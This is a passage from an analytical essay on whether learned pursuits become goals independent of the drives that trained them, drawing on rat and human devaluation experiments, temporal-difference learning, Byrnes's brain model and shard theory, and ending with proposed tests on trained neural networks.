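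Even for a simple need like thirst, satisfaction has more than one part. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals could peck a key that delivered water either to the mouth or, through a tube, straight to the stomach. They took up the key that gave water by mouth and stopped pecking it as their thirst eased, but they never took up the key that filled the stomach. They needed the same amount of water before they stopped, whichever way it arrived. Apparently the taste or feel of water made pecking worthwhile, while the total amount of water ended the thirst. An experimenter who wants to rule out both as motives should let an animal eat or drink its fill, rather than only filling its stomach through a tube.

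### Rats that run on a full stomach

In 1941 the psychologist E. E. Anderson proposed that a drive can become "externalized". He thought that when a hungry rat runs the same maze day after day, the maze itself comes to arouse part of the hunger, and can still do so after the rat has eaten. This is remapping, because the drive is still hunger and only its trigger is new. But Anderson's experiments also bear on whether a learned pursuit can continue without the bodily need.

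Behan (1949), in *An Investigation of Some Factors Relevant to the Development of a Secondary Hunger Drive*, summarises experiments on this question. In one, feeding rats before they ran a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions disturbed their performance more early in training than late, whereas removing the food from the end of the maze disturbed it more late in training. In another, Anderson gave hungry rats 73 rewarded trials in one maze and then moved them to two new mazes. Some were now full and found no food at the end, but they still improved markedly and did better than rats without the earlier training.

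That looks like motivation without hunger, but the trained rats had also had 73 chances to learn how mazes work. They may have been less frightened or better at avoiding dead ends. Being lifted out at the end might also have been a reward. The comparison would be more convincing if the other rats had spent as long in a maze without finding food there.

Other results were less favourable to Anderson. Clark Hull had expected a well-practised response to keep some of its strength even without hunger. In 1945 Sigmund Koch and W. J. Daniel trained rats to press a bar for food until more practice could hardly strengthen the response. Once fully fed, the rats barely pressed the bar.

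Neal Miller reported in 1947 that he had trained hungry rats to go from a white compartment to a black one for food, and other rats to do the same to escape electric shocks. He then tested the rats when they were neither hungry nor being shocked. The food-trained rats gave up sooner than the shock-trained rats and failed to learn a new response that the shock-trained rats learned. However, Miller found that the food-trained rats kept running for longer after a meal if he sometimes delayed them at a door on the way.

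Behan's own experiment showed most clearly how long the effect lasts. He trained 12 hungry rats, over 60 trials each, to run down a straight alley to a white box containing a food pellet. He then let them eat freely for 48 hours and, just before the test, offered them unlimited amounts of the food they used to find in the box. Another 12 rats were just as full but had never run for food in the alley. On the first test trial, with no food in the box, the trained rats reached it in a median time of 3.0 seconds, compared with 36.5 seconds for the untrained rats.

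The trained rats soon slowed down. Their median time was 5.5 seconds on the second trial, 29 on the third and 40 on the fifth. The untrained rats took 44 seconds on the fifth trial. The differences between the two groups were statistically significant only on the first two trials.

Behan then moved the rats to a maze with a single junction, where one arm led to the white box and the other to a black one. If the trained rats wanted to reach the white box, they should have learned which way to turn. Over 15 trials, they did no better than the others. Feeding half of each group in the white box six hours after each day's trials, to restore its association with food, made no difference.

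Behan concluded that no new drive was needed to explain the fast first run. In Hull's theory, the strength of a response is the strength of a habit multiplied by the total drive. A full rat still has other needs, which Behan called residual drive. Suppose the residual drive is 0.1 for all the rats, the trained rats' habit of running is 10, and the untrained rats' habit is 1. Their responses then have strengths of 1 and 0.1, so the trained rats run faster even though both groups have the same drive. Behan also noticed that many rats entering the white box went straight to the dish and seized the food, but none tried to eat it. He suspected that the alley had come to trigger parts of the eating response, such as chewing and salivating, and that these spurred the rats on until repeated trials without food weakened the responses.

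This explanation is plausible, but the experiment may not have tested Anderson's view fairly. The rats reached the second maze only after five unrewarded runs, when their advantage had faded, and any desire for the white box might have faded with it. A fairer test would have put newly trained rats straight into the second maze. Behan could also have missed a small effect, because each of the four groups in that maze had only six rats.

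An experiment by Gregory Kimble suggests that such effects can recover. Kimble trained rats to push a panel for food, fed them fully, and tested them in five trials a day for four days. They slowed down within each day, but responded quickly again at the start of the next. So a rat that stops responding after a few minutes may not have lost whatever made it respond.

William Estes asked whether a learned reward needs the drive that gave it value. He trained thirsty rats to work for water that came with a click, then tested them when they were hungry, with the click as the only reward. After 6 hours without food, they worked no longer with the click than without it, but after 23 hours, the click kept them working longer. Strong enough hunger could apparently sustain the value that the click had acquired through thirst. This complicates a satiation test that removes only one drive at a time,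 because another drive may sustain the reward's value.

### Habits that ignore their results

People often flick a light switch during a power cut, even when they know nothing will happen. They do it out of habit, not because they want to flick switches for the sake of it. A familiar situation triggers a habit whether or not the result is worth having at the moment.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a way to detect habits. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the usual version in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then devalue the pellets, making the rats want them less, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them ill after eating. They then return the rats to the lever but withhold the food, because a rat that found disgusting pellets in the tray could learn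 during the test to stop pressing. If a rat presses less than one whose food has kept its value, it must have learned that pressing produces the pellets and be taking account of their present value. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed.

After moderate training, rats usually press less for devalued food, but after extensive training they often press just as much. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces data from a study in which the effect of devaluation depended on whether rats had earned 120 or 360 rewards. Pressing that persists after devaluation passes the satiation test, but it is what we would expect if the rats were acting from habit.

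Experimenters can check that the food has lost its value. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats that had learned to associate sucrose pellets with illness pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came, but pressed less once the pellets arrived. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists* (2013), rats given amphetamine kept pressing after their food was devalued, but visited the food tray only 39 per cent as often as before, compared with 109 per cent for rats whose food had kept its value. The same rat can therefore keep pressing regardless of the food's value while visiting the tray less because the food has lost value.

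But more practice doesn't always produce a habit. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats still took account of the value of food after extensive training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), Iguchi and colleagues tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training and found that only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation of the food. Rats are unlikely to have a strong habit after two days, so insensitivity to devaluation may not always indicate one.

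The evidence from people is weaker still. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one snack until they no longer found it appealing. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues did not find this effect of practice in five experiments, two of which closely followed Tricomi's. In the others, people pressed pedals to avoid shocks or unpleasant noises, or pressed keys to earn points. In one of these, participants watched the experimenters disconnect the shock electrode. Those who had practiced for 33 trials with each signal were no more likely to keep trying to avoid the shock than those who had practiced for 2.

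The training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a study of daily life in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form. They also note that devaluation tests can't distinguish a strong habit from weak control over one's actions, since either could make a person keep pressing.

A later dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether a human participant has stopped wanting something. Two groups repeated Tricomi's experiment again and found no effect of practice, but most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after one day. The groups concluded that habits had formed almost at once. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these participants still wanted the snack. Participants weren't going to eat it during the test and could take it home, so it made sense to earn more.

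Vázquez-Millán and colleagues repeated the experiment with money in place of snacks, and devalued one outcome by turning it from a gain into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 adjusted strongly, and most of the other 36 adjusted to a lesser degree. Strong adjustment was more common after three days of training (40 of 52 students) than after one (31 of 55). Students who still liked the devalued outcome changed their behaviour less, and the same pattern appeared in the data from the two earlier studies. These correlations were weak, between about 0.2 and 0.3, so lingering desire probably explains only some of the pressing. Losing money is a stronger reason to stop than being full, so the two kinds of experiment are hard to compare.

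*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments that used a different method. People learned that pressing a key made a reward more likely, then the researchers changed the rules so that pressing made it less likely. Three days of practice didn't make people slower to cut back on pressing than a shorter period did.

Practice does affect what people do when they have to hurry. Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught people which response went with each of four pictures, then swapped the responses for two of them. People with four days of practice gave the old responses more often than people with one session, but only when they had very little time to prepare. A pianist who has planned her evening without rushing is therefore unlikely to be acting purely from habit, although habit may influence which piece she plays first.

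### Signals that keep their value

A signal for food can also keep its influence after the food has lost its value. In 1975 Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla first taught rats that one signal meant food, then presented a second signal followed only by the first. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. Both signals made the rats more active. The experimenters then devalued the food, either by feeding the rats until they were full or by spinning them at high speed after they had eaten. The first signal lost much of its effect, but the second kept nearly all of its own.

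So the rats weren't responding to the second signal by working out that it led to the first and then to food, and checking whether they wanted food. An earlier experiment by Ross Rizley and Rescorla, which used fear instead of food, supports the same conclusion. They repeated the first signal without shocks until it no longer frightened the rats, but the rats still feared the second. In both cases the animals seem to have attached a response directly to the second signal. But fidgeting at a signal is not a goal, so to learn whether a rat wants a signal, we have to let the rat do something to get it.

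*The amygdala*, a review of that brain region, describes the standard procedure. A rat first hears a tone paired with food. Later, with no food available, it finds two levers, one that sounds the tone and one that does nothing. If the rat learns to press the lever that sounds the tone, the tone has become a conditioned reinforcer, a learned reward that can teach the rat something new.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*, found that rats can still learn a new response to get a signal for food after the food itself has lost its value. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) interprets this as evidence that the signal had acquired a cached value, a stored estimate that the rat didn't revise when the food was devalued, which then counted as part of the rat's reward.

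This is stronger evidence for a new goal than anything in Behan's experiment, because the rats learned something to get the signal. But devaluing a food doesn't always satisfy hunger. A person who has been ill after eating oysters may be put off them and still be hungry. Unless Parkinson's rats were full as well as averse to the food, their hunger could have kept the signal valuable, as it did for Estes's click.

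### A stronger test

Persistence by itself can come from habit, another old drive, or preparation for a need that will return. We can rule out more of these explanations by requiring three things together.

To count as a new goal, the pursuit must continue after the old drive is satisfied. It must also weaken when its own object loses value, which a habit doesn't do, and it must be able to motivate the learning of new behaviour. This last requirement addresses Behan's residual drive, because a habit of running straight ahead doesn't help in choosing between left and right.

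The pursuit's "own object" depends on what we suspect the animal is pursuing. Spoiling the pellets for a rat that presses a lever tests whether the rat is pressing for the pellets. If we suspect that the rat now values pressing for its own sake, the object is the press, perhaps the lever's movement or noise. Spoiling the pellets then tests only whether pressing can survive without its old reward. We would have to spoil the lever's movement or noise to apply the second requirement.

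No experimenter seems to have done the equivalent for the white box, the lever or the tone, so the table covers only the other two requirements.

| Experiment | Did the pursuit survive? | Did it motivate new learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson's full rats in new mazes | Yes | Apparently, but practice with mazes may explain it |
| Koch and Daniel's bar press | Barely | Not tested |
| Miller's rats trained with food | Briefly | No |
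| Behan's alley and second maze | For about two trials | No |
| Lever presses after long training | Often | Not tested |
| Holland and Rescorla's second signal | Yes | Not tested |
| Parkinson and colleagues' food signal | Yes, after the food lost its value | Yes |

Miller's shocked rats show why the first requirement is easy to misapply. They kept leaving the white compartment after the shocks stopped, and they learned a new way out. But the compartment still frightened them, so stopping the shocks hadn't satisfied their fear. The old drive remained active with a new trigger, which makes this a clear case of remapping. To apply the first requirement, Miller would have needed to calm the rats, perhaps with a drug, and then see whether they still tried to leave.

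A better experiment on food would start like Behan's. The experimenter would train hungry rats to run to a white box, feed them fully, and immediately test whether they could learn a new route to it. The experimenter would then place some of them in the box by hand and make it unpleasant, for instance with a mild shock. Rats that had been running for the sake of the box should hold back the first time they are returned to the start of the alley, while rats running from habit should set off as usual. The shocks have to happen away from the alley, because punishing the run itself could suppress a habit too.

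For the pianist, the birthday party deals with the first requirement. For the second, suppose a fault makes her digital piano sound terrible. If she still sits down at eight o'clock and plays for as long as ever, she may be following a routine, but if she plays much less until she can get it repaired, the sound matters to her. For the third, suppose nobody in town repairs such pianos. If she learns to solder so that she can fix it, her wish to play has motivated her to do something new to her.

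This test, like the cut in the numerical example, covers only the drive we weaken. A wish for mastery would also explain why a piano with a broken sound frustrates her and why she is willing to learn soldering. That wish is much harder to satisfy than a wish for approval.

### Drives that are never full

Hunger has something like a set point, but it is less clear that curiosity and the desire for status do. A reader who finishes a detective novel no longer wonders who the murderer was, but may start another the same evening. The ending can satisfy her curiosity about one question without satisfying her curiosity in general. If she reads the same novel a third time, she can't be trying to find out who the murderer was, but she might still be curious about how the author laid the clues.

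The set point for status may move. An actor who was once thrilled by a mention in the local paper may need a national award ten years later to feel the same thrill. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, if every unit of admiration raises his set point by one unit, he never gets closer to it. More admiration would then leave the drive as strong as before, and we couldn't tell from his continued acting whether he had acquired a new goal.

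We don't need to satisfy a drive completely, though, as long as we can weaken it by a known amount. Suppose each compliment the pianist hears in a weekend is worth less to her than the one before, but always worth something. After enough of them, the next might have a tenth of its usual value. The numerical example used the same cut to separate the two accounts, so each account makes the same prediction as it did there about whether she prefers to play alone. As before, we would have to measure the cut by something other than her playing.

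If we can't weaken a drive, we may be able to strengthen it by depriving the agent of what satisfies it. Butler's monkeys generally opened their window more often after a few hours without a view. If the pianist's friends ignored her for a month and she began to play alone more, this would suggest her playing still served the wish for approval. But she might also play more simply because she had fewer invitations.

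Even with food, a defender of the old drive can say that the animal wasn't completely full, and sometimes this is true. *Eight drive-reward combinations* reports on rats that kept running down a runway after the experimenters had fed them. The group that still ate a little at the end gave up more slowly than the groups that no longer received food. Sołtysik (1975), in *Post-consummatory arousal of drive as a mechanism of incentive motivation*, argued that food quiets the drive while it lasts and that the drive revives afterwards, so a small snack before a test might leave an animal hungrier than no snack. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, explains that how sated we are depends on the variety of things we have consumed, as well as on how much and how recently. A diner who can't face more lamb may still want ice cream, and a pianist tired of her friends' compliments might still long for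 her father's.

But the reply has consequences we can check. In the worked example, a pellet was worth 19 to a rat 10 units short of food and only 1 to a rat 1 unit short. If the rat runs just for the pellet it is about to eat, a 1-unit shortage can explain only about a twentieth of the original attraction. Hunger could explain half of it only if the rat were more than 5 units short, and a rat that hungry should eat when offered food. The exact figures depend on the n and m we chose, but anyone who claims that hunger remains has to say how much, and accept what that amount implies about the rat's other behaviour. Behan's rats had eaten freely for two days, and in the second maze they picked up the food in the white box but didn't eat it.

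## Does the new goal have a value of its own in the agent's mind?

We can test whether a goal is new by removing the old drive or satisfying it, then watching what the agent does. A third test is to examine how the agent stores what it wants. By this test, a goal is new if the agent represents it independently of the old drive.

Almost anything passes a test that requires only an independent representation of the outcome. The pianist knows when her electricity bill is due and plans ahead to pay it. She represents paying the bill as clearly as she represents playing a waltz, yet she doesn't want to pay it for its own sake. An agent has to represent an outcome to plan for it, whatever its reasons. So the value the agent attaches to the outcome has to be independent.

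### Where the value comes from

Suppose the pianist lost her wish for approval at six o'clock and is now deciding whether to play tonight. Her decision depends on how she assigns a value to playing.

She might work out the value of playing when she needs it. She predicts what playing will lead to, such as her father's imagined "lovely", and considers how much she wants that now. At one minute past six she doesn't want it at all, so playing is worth nothing to her, and she doesn't have to play and be disappointed to find that out. This is a *computed value*. Computer scientists call the method model-based because it uses a model of what leads to what.

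She might instead rely on a cached value, which is a stored estimate of how rewarding playing is. A similar estimate may have kept the food signal attractive to the rats Parkinson tested. Years of praise have given playing a high value, and she can use that value without thinking about praise, so she still sits down at eight. But her brain keeps adjusting the estimate to match the reward she gets from playing. If that reward came from the wish for approval, the estimate will now begin to fall.

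Or playing might have become a *learned reward*. A well-shaped phrase then raises the cached values of whatever led up to it, as praise used to. The phrase stays just as rewarding if the player stops wanting approval.

A computed value is an old drive applied to a new object, whereas a learned reward is a new goal, as long as the old drive no longer has to maintain it. If the phrase would stop being rewarding after a few years without praise, then praise is still correcting its value, which is only cached and slow to fade.

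People can reasonably disagree about whether a cached value is independent of the old drive, because the answer depends on the timescale. The stored estimate gets her to the piano tonight with no help from the wish for approval, so it looks independent. Over a year, though, it rises and falls with the approval she gets. Similarly, a town with a full reservoir has water on the day its river dries up, but may still need the river to get through the summer.

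There is some reason to think the new goal is only the old drive redirected. When an evening passes without praise, the learning process corrects a high cached value downward. This suggests that the cached value is a prediction of what the old drive will deliver, not a separate value. But this argument holds only while the correction continues.

### A cached value after the praise stops

The standard rule for correcting cached values is temporal-difference learning:

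V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the stored value of the present situation, s′ is the situation that follows, and r is the reward received on the way. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α determines how much one experience can change the stored value. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things turned out than predicted from the stored value.

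Suppose the discount factor γ is 1 and the learning rate α is 0.2. Praise worth 10 has followed the pianist's playing for years, so playing has a cached value of 10. Then the praise stops. On the first evening without it, the reward r is 0 and nothing further follows, so the error is −10 and the value drops by 2, to 8. The next evening it drops to 6.4.

Suppose she also starts plugging in headphones before she plays. This is new to her, so its value starts at 0. But it leads to playing, which still has a value of 10 the first time she plugs them in. The error is therefore +10, and the value of plugging in headphones rises to 2, even though nobody has ever praised her for it.

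Suppose instead that only 2 of the original 10 units came from praise and the other 8 came from the sound of the music, which had become a learned reward. When the praise stops, r falls to 8, not 0.

| Evenings without praise | Playing (cached value only) | Headphones (cached value only) | Playing (learned reward) | Headphones (learned reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 9.6 | 2 |
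| 5 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

After one evening the headphones have the same value in both cases. An agent can therefore learn something new from a cached value for a while, even though the reward behind it has gone. This weakens one requirement of the stronger satiation test, that a new goal must be able to motivate new learning. Parkinson's rats met that requirement, but they would also have met it with only a cached value. To tell a cached value from a value of the goal's own, an experimenter has to continue until a cached value would have faded.

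The pianist has kept playing for forty years. At 200 evenings a year, even a learning rate of 0.001 would have reduced a cached value of 10 to less than 0.01. So what is left of the value she learned from her parents' praise can't explain why she still plays. Either something still rewards her, whether an old drive or a new one, or the stored value wasn't corrected as the rule predicts. But the rule doesn't fully describe real learning, since it can't explain why Kimble's rats recovered their speed overnight.

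### A repulsive lever becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a learned value has to change gradually. They taught 12 rats that when a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, they would get a squirt of salt water in the mouth. The water was three times as salty as seawater, and rats normally find it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall preceded a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever preceded nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

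These rats had never been seriously short of salt. One night the researchers injected them with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency, and the next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

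A cached value can't explain the change by itself. The rats had had only unpleasant experiences with the salt lever, so its stored value was negative. Under the temporal-difference rule, that value could rise only after something better than expected had followed the lever, but the rats approached it before tasting any salt in their new condition. They must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, as well as how unpleasant the taste had been. Robinson and Berridge conclude that when the rats encountered the lever again, they recomputed its value by combining this memory with their present bodily state.

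They describe the calculation with a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later rewards, the model adds a term for the animal's state to the learned value:

present value = r + log κ

In the state in which the animal learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If the salt lever's learned value is −3 and the deficiency raises κ to 150, the logarithm is about 5 and the lever's value rises to about 2. But if the deficiency added 5 to every lever, the one that predicted nothing would have become attractive too, so the adjustment has to apply only to cues for salt. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, therefore argue that the rats' predictions must include the identity of the outcome and not just its value.

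This is a very clear case of remapping. Rats have an innate appetite for salt when they need it, even if they have never needed it before, and the lever attracted them only while they had that need. Someone who saw the rats only on the day they were gnawing the metal might have thought they had come to want levers. The psychologist Frederick Toates had suggested in the 1980s that how strongly a learned cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's present state (Berridge, 2018, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*).

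In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024), Steven Byrnes, the AI researcher who proposed replacing the desire for status with a narrower drive, points out a gap in the argument. The rats may have occasionally been slightly short of salt while growing up, and their feed may have tasted slightly salty. They could then have learned that saltiness is good when they are short of salt, and extended that lesson to an extreme shortage. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he thinks researchers should check it.

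It is also unclear which brain circuits perform this computation. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that several regions connected with dopamine were most active when the salt lever appeared while the rats were salt-deficient. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in one of those regions, the nucleus accumbens, did not affect salt appetite. An appetite for salt itself may not depend on the same circuits as attraction to a lever.

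### The same animal can use both methods

Rats don't always recompute values so readily. Byrnes contrasts the salt experiment with one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before they saw the lever, and they pressed the lever much more. Rats apparently had to learn from experience how good sugar water is when they're thirsty.

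So an agent can compute part of a value and look up the rest. The experienced rats used the lever as a means to sugar water, which takes a model of what leads to what, but they seem to have relied on a stored memory of what sugar water was worth.

In a 1992 experiment, Balleine trained rats to work for food while they were hungry and tested them when they were full. They still pressed the lever often, but they didn't then open the flap in front of the food tray. Rats that were trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. It seems that the lever kept the value it had during training while the flap's value depended on how hungry the rats were at the time, even though both actions were part of one short routine.

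Byrnes thinks the difference is mainly timing. A rat at the flap is about to eat, while a rat at the lever still has to walk to the tray. He proposes that specific expectations about the body, such as salt or nausea, fade within a few seconds or steps back from the outcome, while a general sense that something is worth doing spreads much further back. The salt lever came just before the squirt, so the expectation of salt was still strong. The flap may also have smelled of food, but a later experiment that tested the effect of distance found a similar pattern.

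Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He began to feel nauseous only when he saw the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. Watermelon had kept its old value for him until he reached the stalls.

A pursuit may therefore have more than one value to the agent. When the pianist turns down a dinner invitation at lunchtime so that she can play, she may be using a cached value, but when she hears the first chord, she may be responding to what she wants at that moment. Tests at these two times could give different results.

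Dayan and Berridge raise another possibility, which they call defocusing. After long training, an animal's expectation of a particular food may blur into an expectation of something tasty. If the experimenters then make that food repulsive, the blurred expectation survives, and the animal keeps working. Researchers using a devaluation test would count this as a habit or a cached value, although the animal is still predicting an outcome that its hunger makes attractive.

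They tell the two apart with the example of a person who smells food cooking in a London street and feels hungry without knowing what the food is. If she has read that street food in London is unhygienic, the smell may attract her less, because what she read bears on what she expects to eat. A pure cached value contains no information about food, so what she read would not affect it, and it would change only after she had tried the food again.

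### Separate values and a common currency

We might try to settle this by finding where the brain keeps its values. If it kept the value of playing separate from the value of approval, playing might look like a new goal.

Animals keep track of different outcomes separately. If a light already predicts food, they learn little about a tone added to the light, because the food is no surprise. But Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment in which animals did learn about the added signal when the experimenters switched to a different food of equal value. If the animals had stored only how good the outcome was, the switch would have made no difference. A signal for one food can also make a rat work harder specifically for that food.

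Other results suggest that animals store value in a more general form. A signal for one food can make a rat work harder for a different food, and animals sometimes respond to the absence of something bad much as they respond to something good. Dayan and Berridge warn that a vague expectation of "tasty food" could produce the first effect. They suggest extending the experiments to quite different kinds of reward, and testing animals when they are hungry and when they are thirsty.

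Brain studies also show both. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, tracked the value of one particular juice on offer, while others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. In 2013 Daniel McNamee and colleagues scanned people who were evaluating food, money and consumer goods. One area of the prefrontal cortex had a similar pattern for value across the categories, but areas below it had separate patterns for food and for consumer goods.

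We can't tell whether a goal is new from whether the brain codes its value in a common currency or separately. A common currency lets an agent compare things it wants for unrelated reasons, just as a shop records its sales of fruit and newspapers in pounds even though people don't buy newspapers in order to get fruit. And even if the pianist's brain stored the value of playing in a place of its own, that value could still depend on the wish for approval.

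How the pianist responds when she gets what she is after might be better evidence. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, holds that an animal both works to get a reward and responds emotionally on receiving it, whether it is a reward through genes or perhaps through learning. If a well-shaped phrase is a learned reward for the pianist, she should enjoy hearing it as well as feel drawn to the keyboard. Attraction alone would be weak evidence, since in *Wanting what hurts* (2025), stimulating certain neurons in the amygdala led rats to seek out something painful. Enjoyment doesn't settle the matter either, because an old drive such as the wish for mastery could produce it.

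### If the innate signal stops

The dispute about cached values also arises, on a larger scale, in two accounts of how people acquire values. Both treat the brain as a system that learns by reinforcement, and both come from researchers who want to know what goals a trained AI might develop.

In Byrnes's model, most of the brain learns from experience, but genes specify circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part produces thoughts, including plans, and learned predictors estimate how good each thought is overall and which bodily reactions will follow. The innate circuits combine these estimates with information such as hunger and pain to set the thought's actual value, which also trains the predictors. Byrnes suggests that in the salt experiment, the predictors still rated the lever as bad but also predicted salt, and the innate circuits of a salt-deprived rat overrode the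 bad rating.

On this account, a learned desire is a prediction that innate circuits keep correcting. Byrnes thinks this applies even to high ideals, so that a hunger striker's desire for freedom comes ultimately from innate drives, just as the desire to eat does. He asks what else would explain why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing banknotes.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward shard theory in 2022. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the programme, says the programme aims to explain how an agent's reinforcement history relates to the values it learns. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuits, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a "shard",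 an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's goals but is not usually a goal itself. The person in the example ends up wanting to see his friend, and may not care at all about the activity in his reward circuits.

Suppose an illness stops this man's innate circuits from responding to friendly smiles. Both accounts predict that he will still arrange to meet his friend during the first week, because in Byrnes's model the learned predictors still assign the plan a high value, and in shard theory the shard is still there.

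His desire will generally fade over the following months, according to Byrnes's model, because each meeting brings less than the predictors led him to expect, and they adjust. But the innate circuits sometimes accept a predictor's estimate of value as it stands. The estimate is then compared only with itself, so the prediction error is zero and the desire doesn't fade. The innate circuits can still overrule the estimate at any time, as Byrnes could point out, but being able to overrule a desire isn't the same as contributing to its strength.

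According to shard theory, the desire may weaken too if the man's brain keeps learning and the meetings keep disappointing him. But the shard behind it can last without further reward as long as nothing trains against it, which is the case for an artificial network once its developers stop training it. The man may also protect what he values. If he notices that he is losing interest in his friend and regrets it, he can book a weekly dinner. Defenders of shard theory give a similar reason why most people don't want a device that would stimulate their reward circuits directly. They say people judge the device by what they value now, which is mostly not reward.

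Byrnes supports his view with the example of a game-playing program whose reward is always zero. It would act at random for ever and never begin to fight for justice. This shows that such a learner needs some reward to form desires, which shard theorists accept. It doesn't show that a desire needs the same reward once it has formed. The question about the banknotes has the same limitation, because it is about why the striker came to care about freedom.

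The salt experiment is harder for shard theory to explain. If reinforcement forms values, the rats should not have been attracted to the salt lever, because nothing good had ever followed it. A defender could reply that the theory concerns learned values, and that gnawing at a cue for salt is an innate response that needs no shard. This is reasonable, but the defender must then accept that an innate drive can attach to a new object immediately, without the slow process the theory describes.

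The pianist is harder for Byrnes, who has to explain what has kept her wanting to play through forty years without praise. He would probably adapt the reply about imagined approval and say that innate circuits respond to thoughts as well as events, so picturing an admirer could keep rewarding her when she plays alone. In that case, if she became too absorbed in the music to have such thoughts, her interest should slowly decline.

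An experiment with salt could show whether a desire is subject to correction. Researchers would keep rats short of sodium and train them to approach a lever that appears before a squirt of salt water, then give them enough sodium for a month. During that month, half of the rats would be shown the lever every day without salt, and the other half would not see it. If the lever's value is computed from current need, neither group should approach it at the end of the month. If the value is cached and depends on experience alone, only the rats that hadn't seen the lever should still approach it. If the lever has become a reward in itself, both groups should. Byrnes's model allows for both groups approaching only if the innate circuits had been accepting the learned estimate. Shard theory could accommodate either of the last two results, unless its defenders specify how much unrewarded exposure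 it takes to eliminate a shard.

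## What do the tests show in trained neural networks?

In the networks researchers have examined, new pursuits usually build on what the networks learned in earlier training, but sometimes they no longer seem to depend on it. No one seems to have run all three tests on the same network.

Networks are still much easier to test than people. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers can read, copy and overwrite them. They can save a network before a round of training and compare it with the trained version. They can copy part of the new version into the old one, or block part of a network and see how it behaves. They can also train the same network twice, with and without an early stage, which makes even the history test practical.

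### What is a network's old drive?

One candidate for the old drive is the training reward, the score that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a network's parameters. Most networks never receive this score after training ends, and they behave the same without it. If the reward is the old drive, then everything a finished network pursues passes the removal test. But if training continues after the reward stops, the same pursuit may fade within a few thousand attempts. The result would then depend on whether the network is still learning, although the test is meant to identify its motives. The reward seems to be part of a goal's history, like the parents' praise in the pianist's case.

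A disposition from earlier training is a better candidate for a drive. If an agent learns to head for blue objects and then learns to head for red crosses, the first tendency existed before the second round of training, so it fits the definition.

Programmers can also build in an explicit reward input, such as a fuel gauge that the agent reads as it runs. Such an input is the closest thing to a rat's hunger, because an experimenter can change the reading without changing the agent's parameters.

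Satiation is harder to translate to neural networks. A network with fixed parameters gives the same output, or draws from the same probabilities, however many times it gets the same input. Satiation therefore has to come through the input, as when the fuel gauge reads full, or through the network's activity, the numbers it computes from the input as it runs.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes activity of this kind in an agent that collects three keys and then a gem in a maze. The activity is strongly negative at the places the agent still has to visit, and it rises to nearly zero around each item once the agent has collected it. Over one episode, average activity in one part of the network rose from −12.6 to −0.8. When the researchers set the activity to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, though all the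 paths were open. This intervention turns off a pursuit without changing any parameters. For the satiation test, though, researchers would have to mark an old target as finished and see whether the agent still pursued a newer one.

| Test | What to do to a network | Result that favours a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the old drive | Block the activity or parameters behind the earlier disposition | The new pursuit continues |
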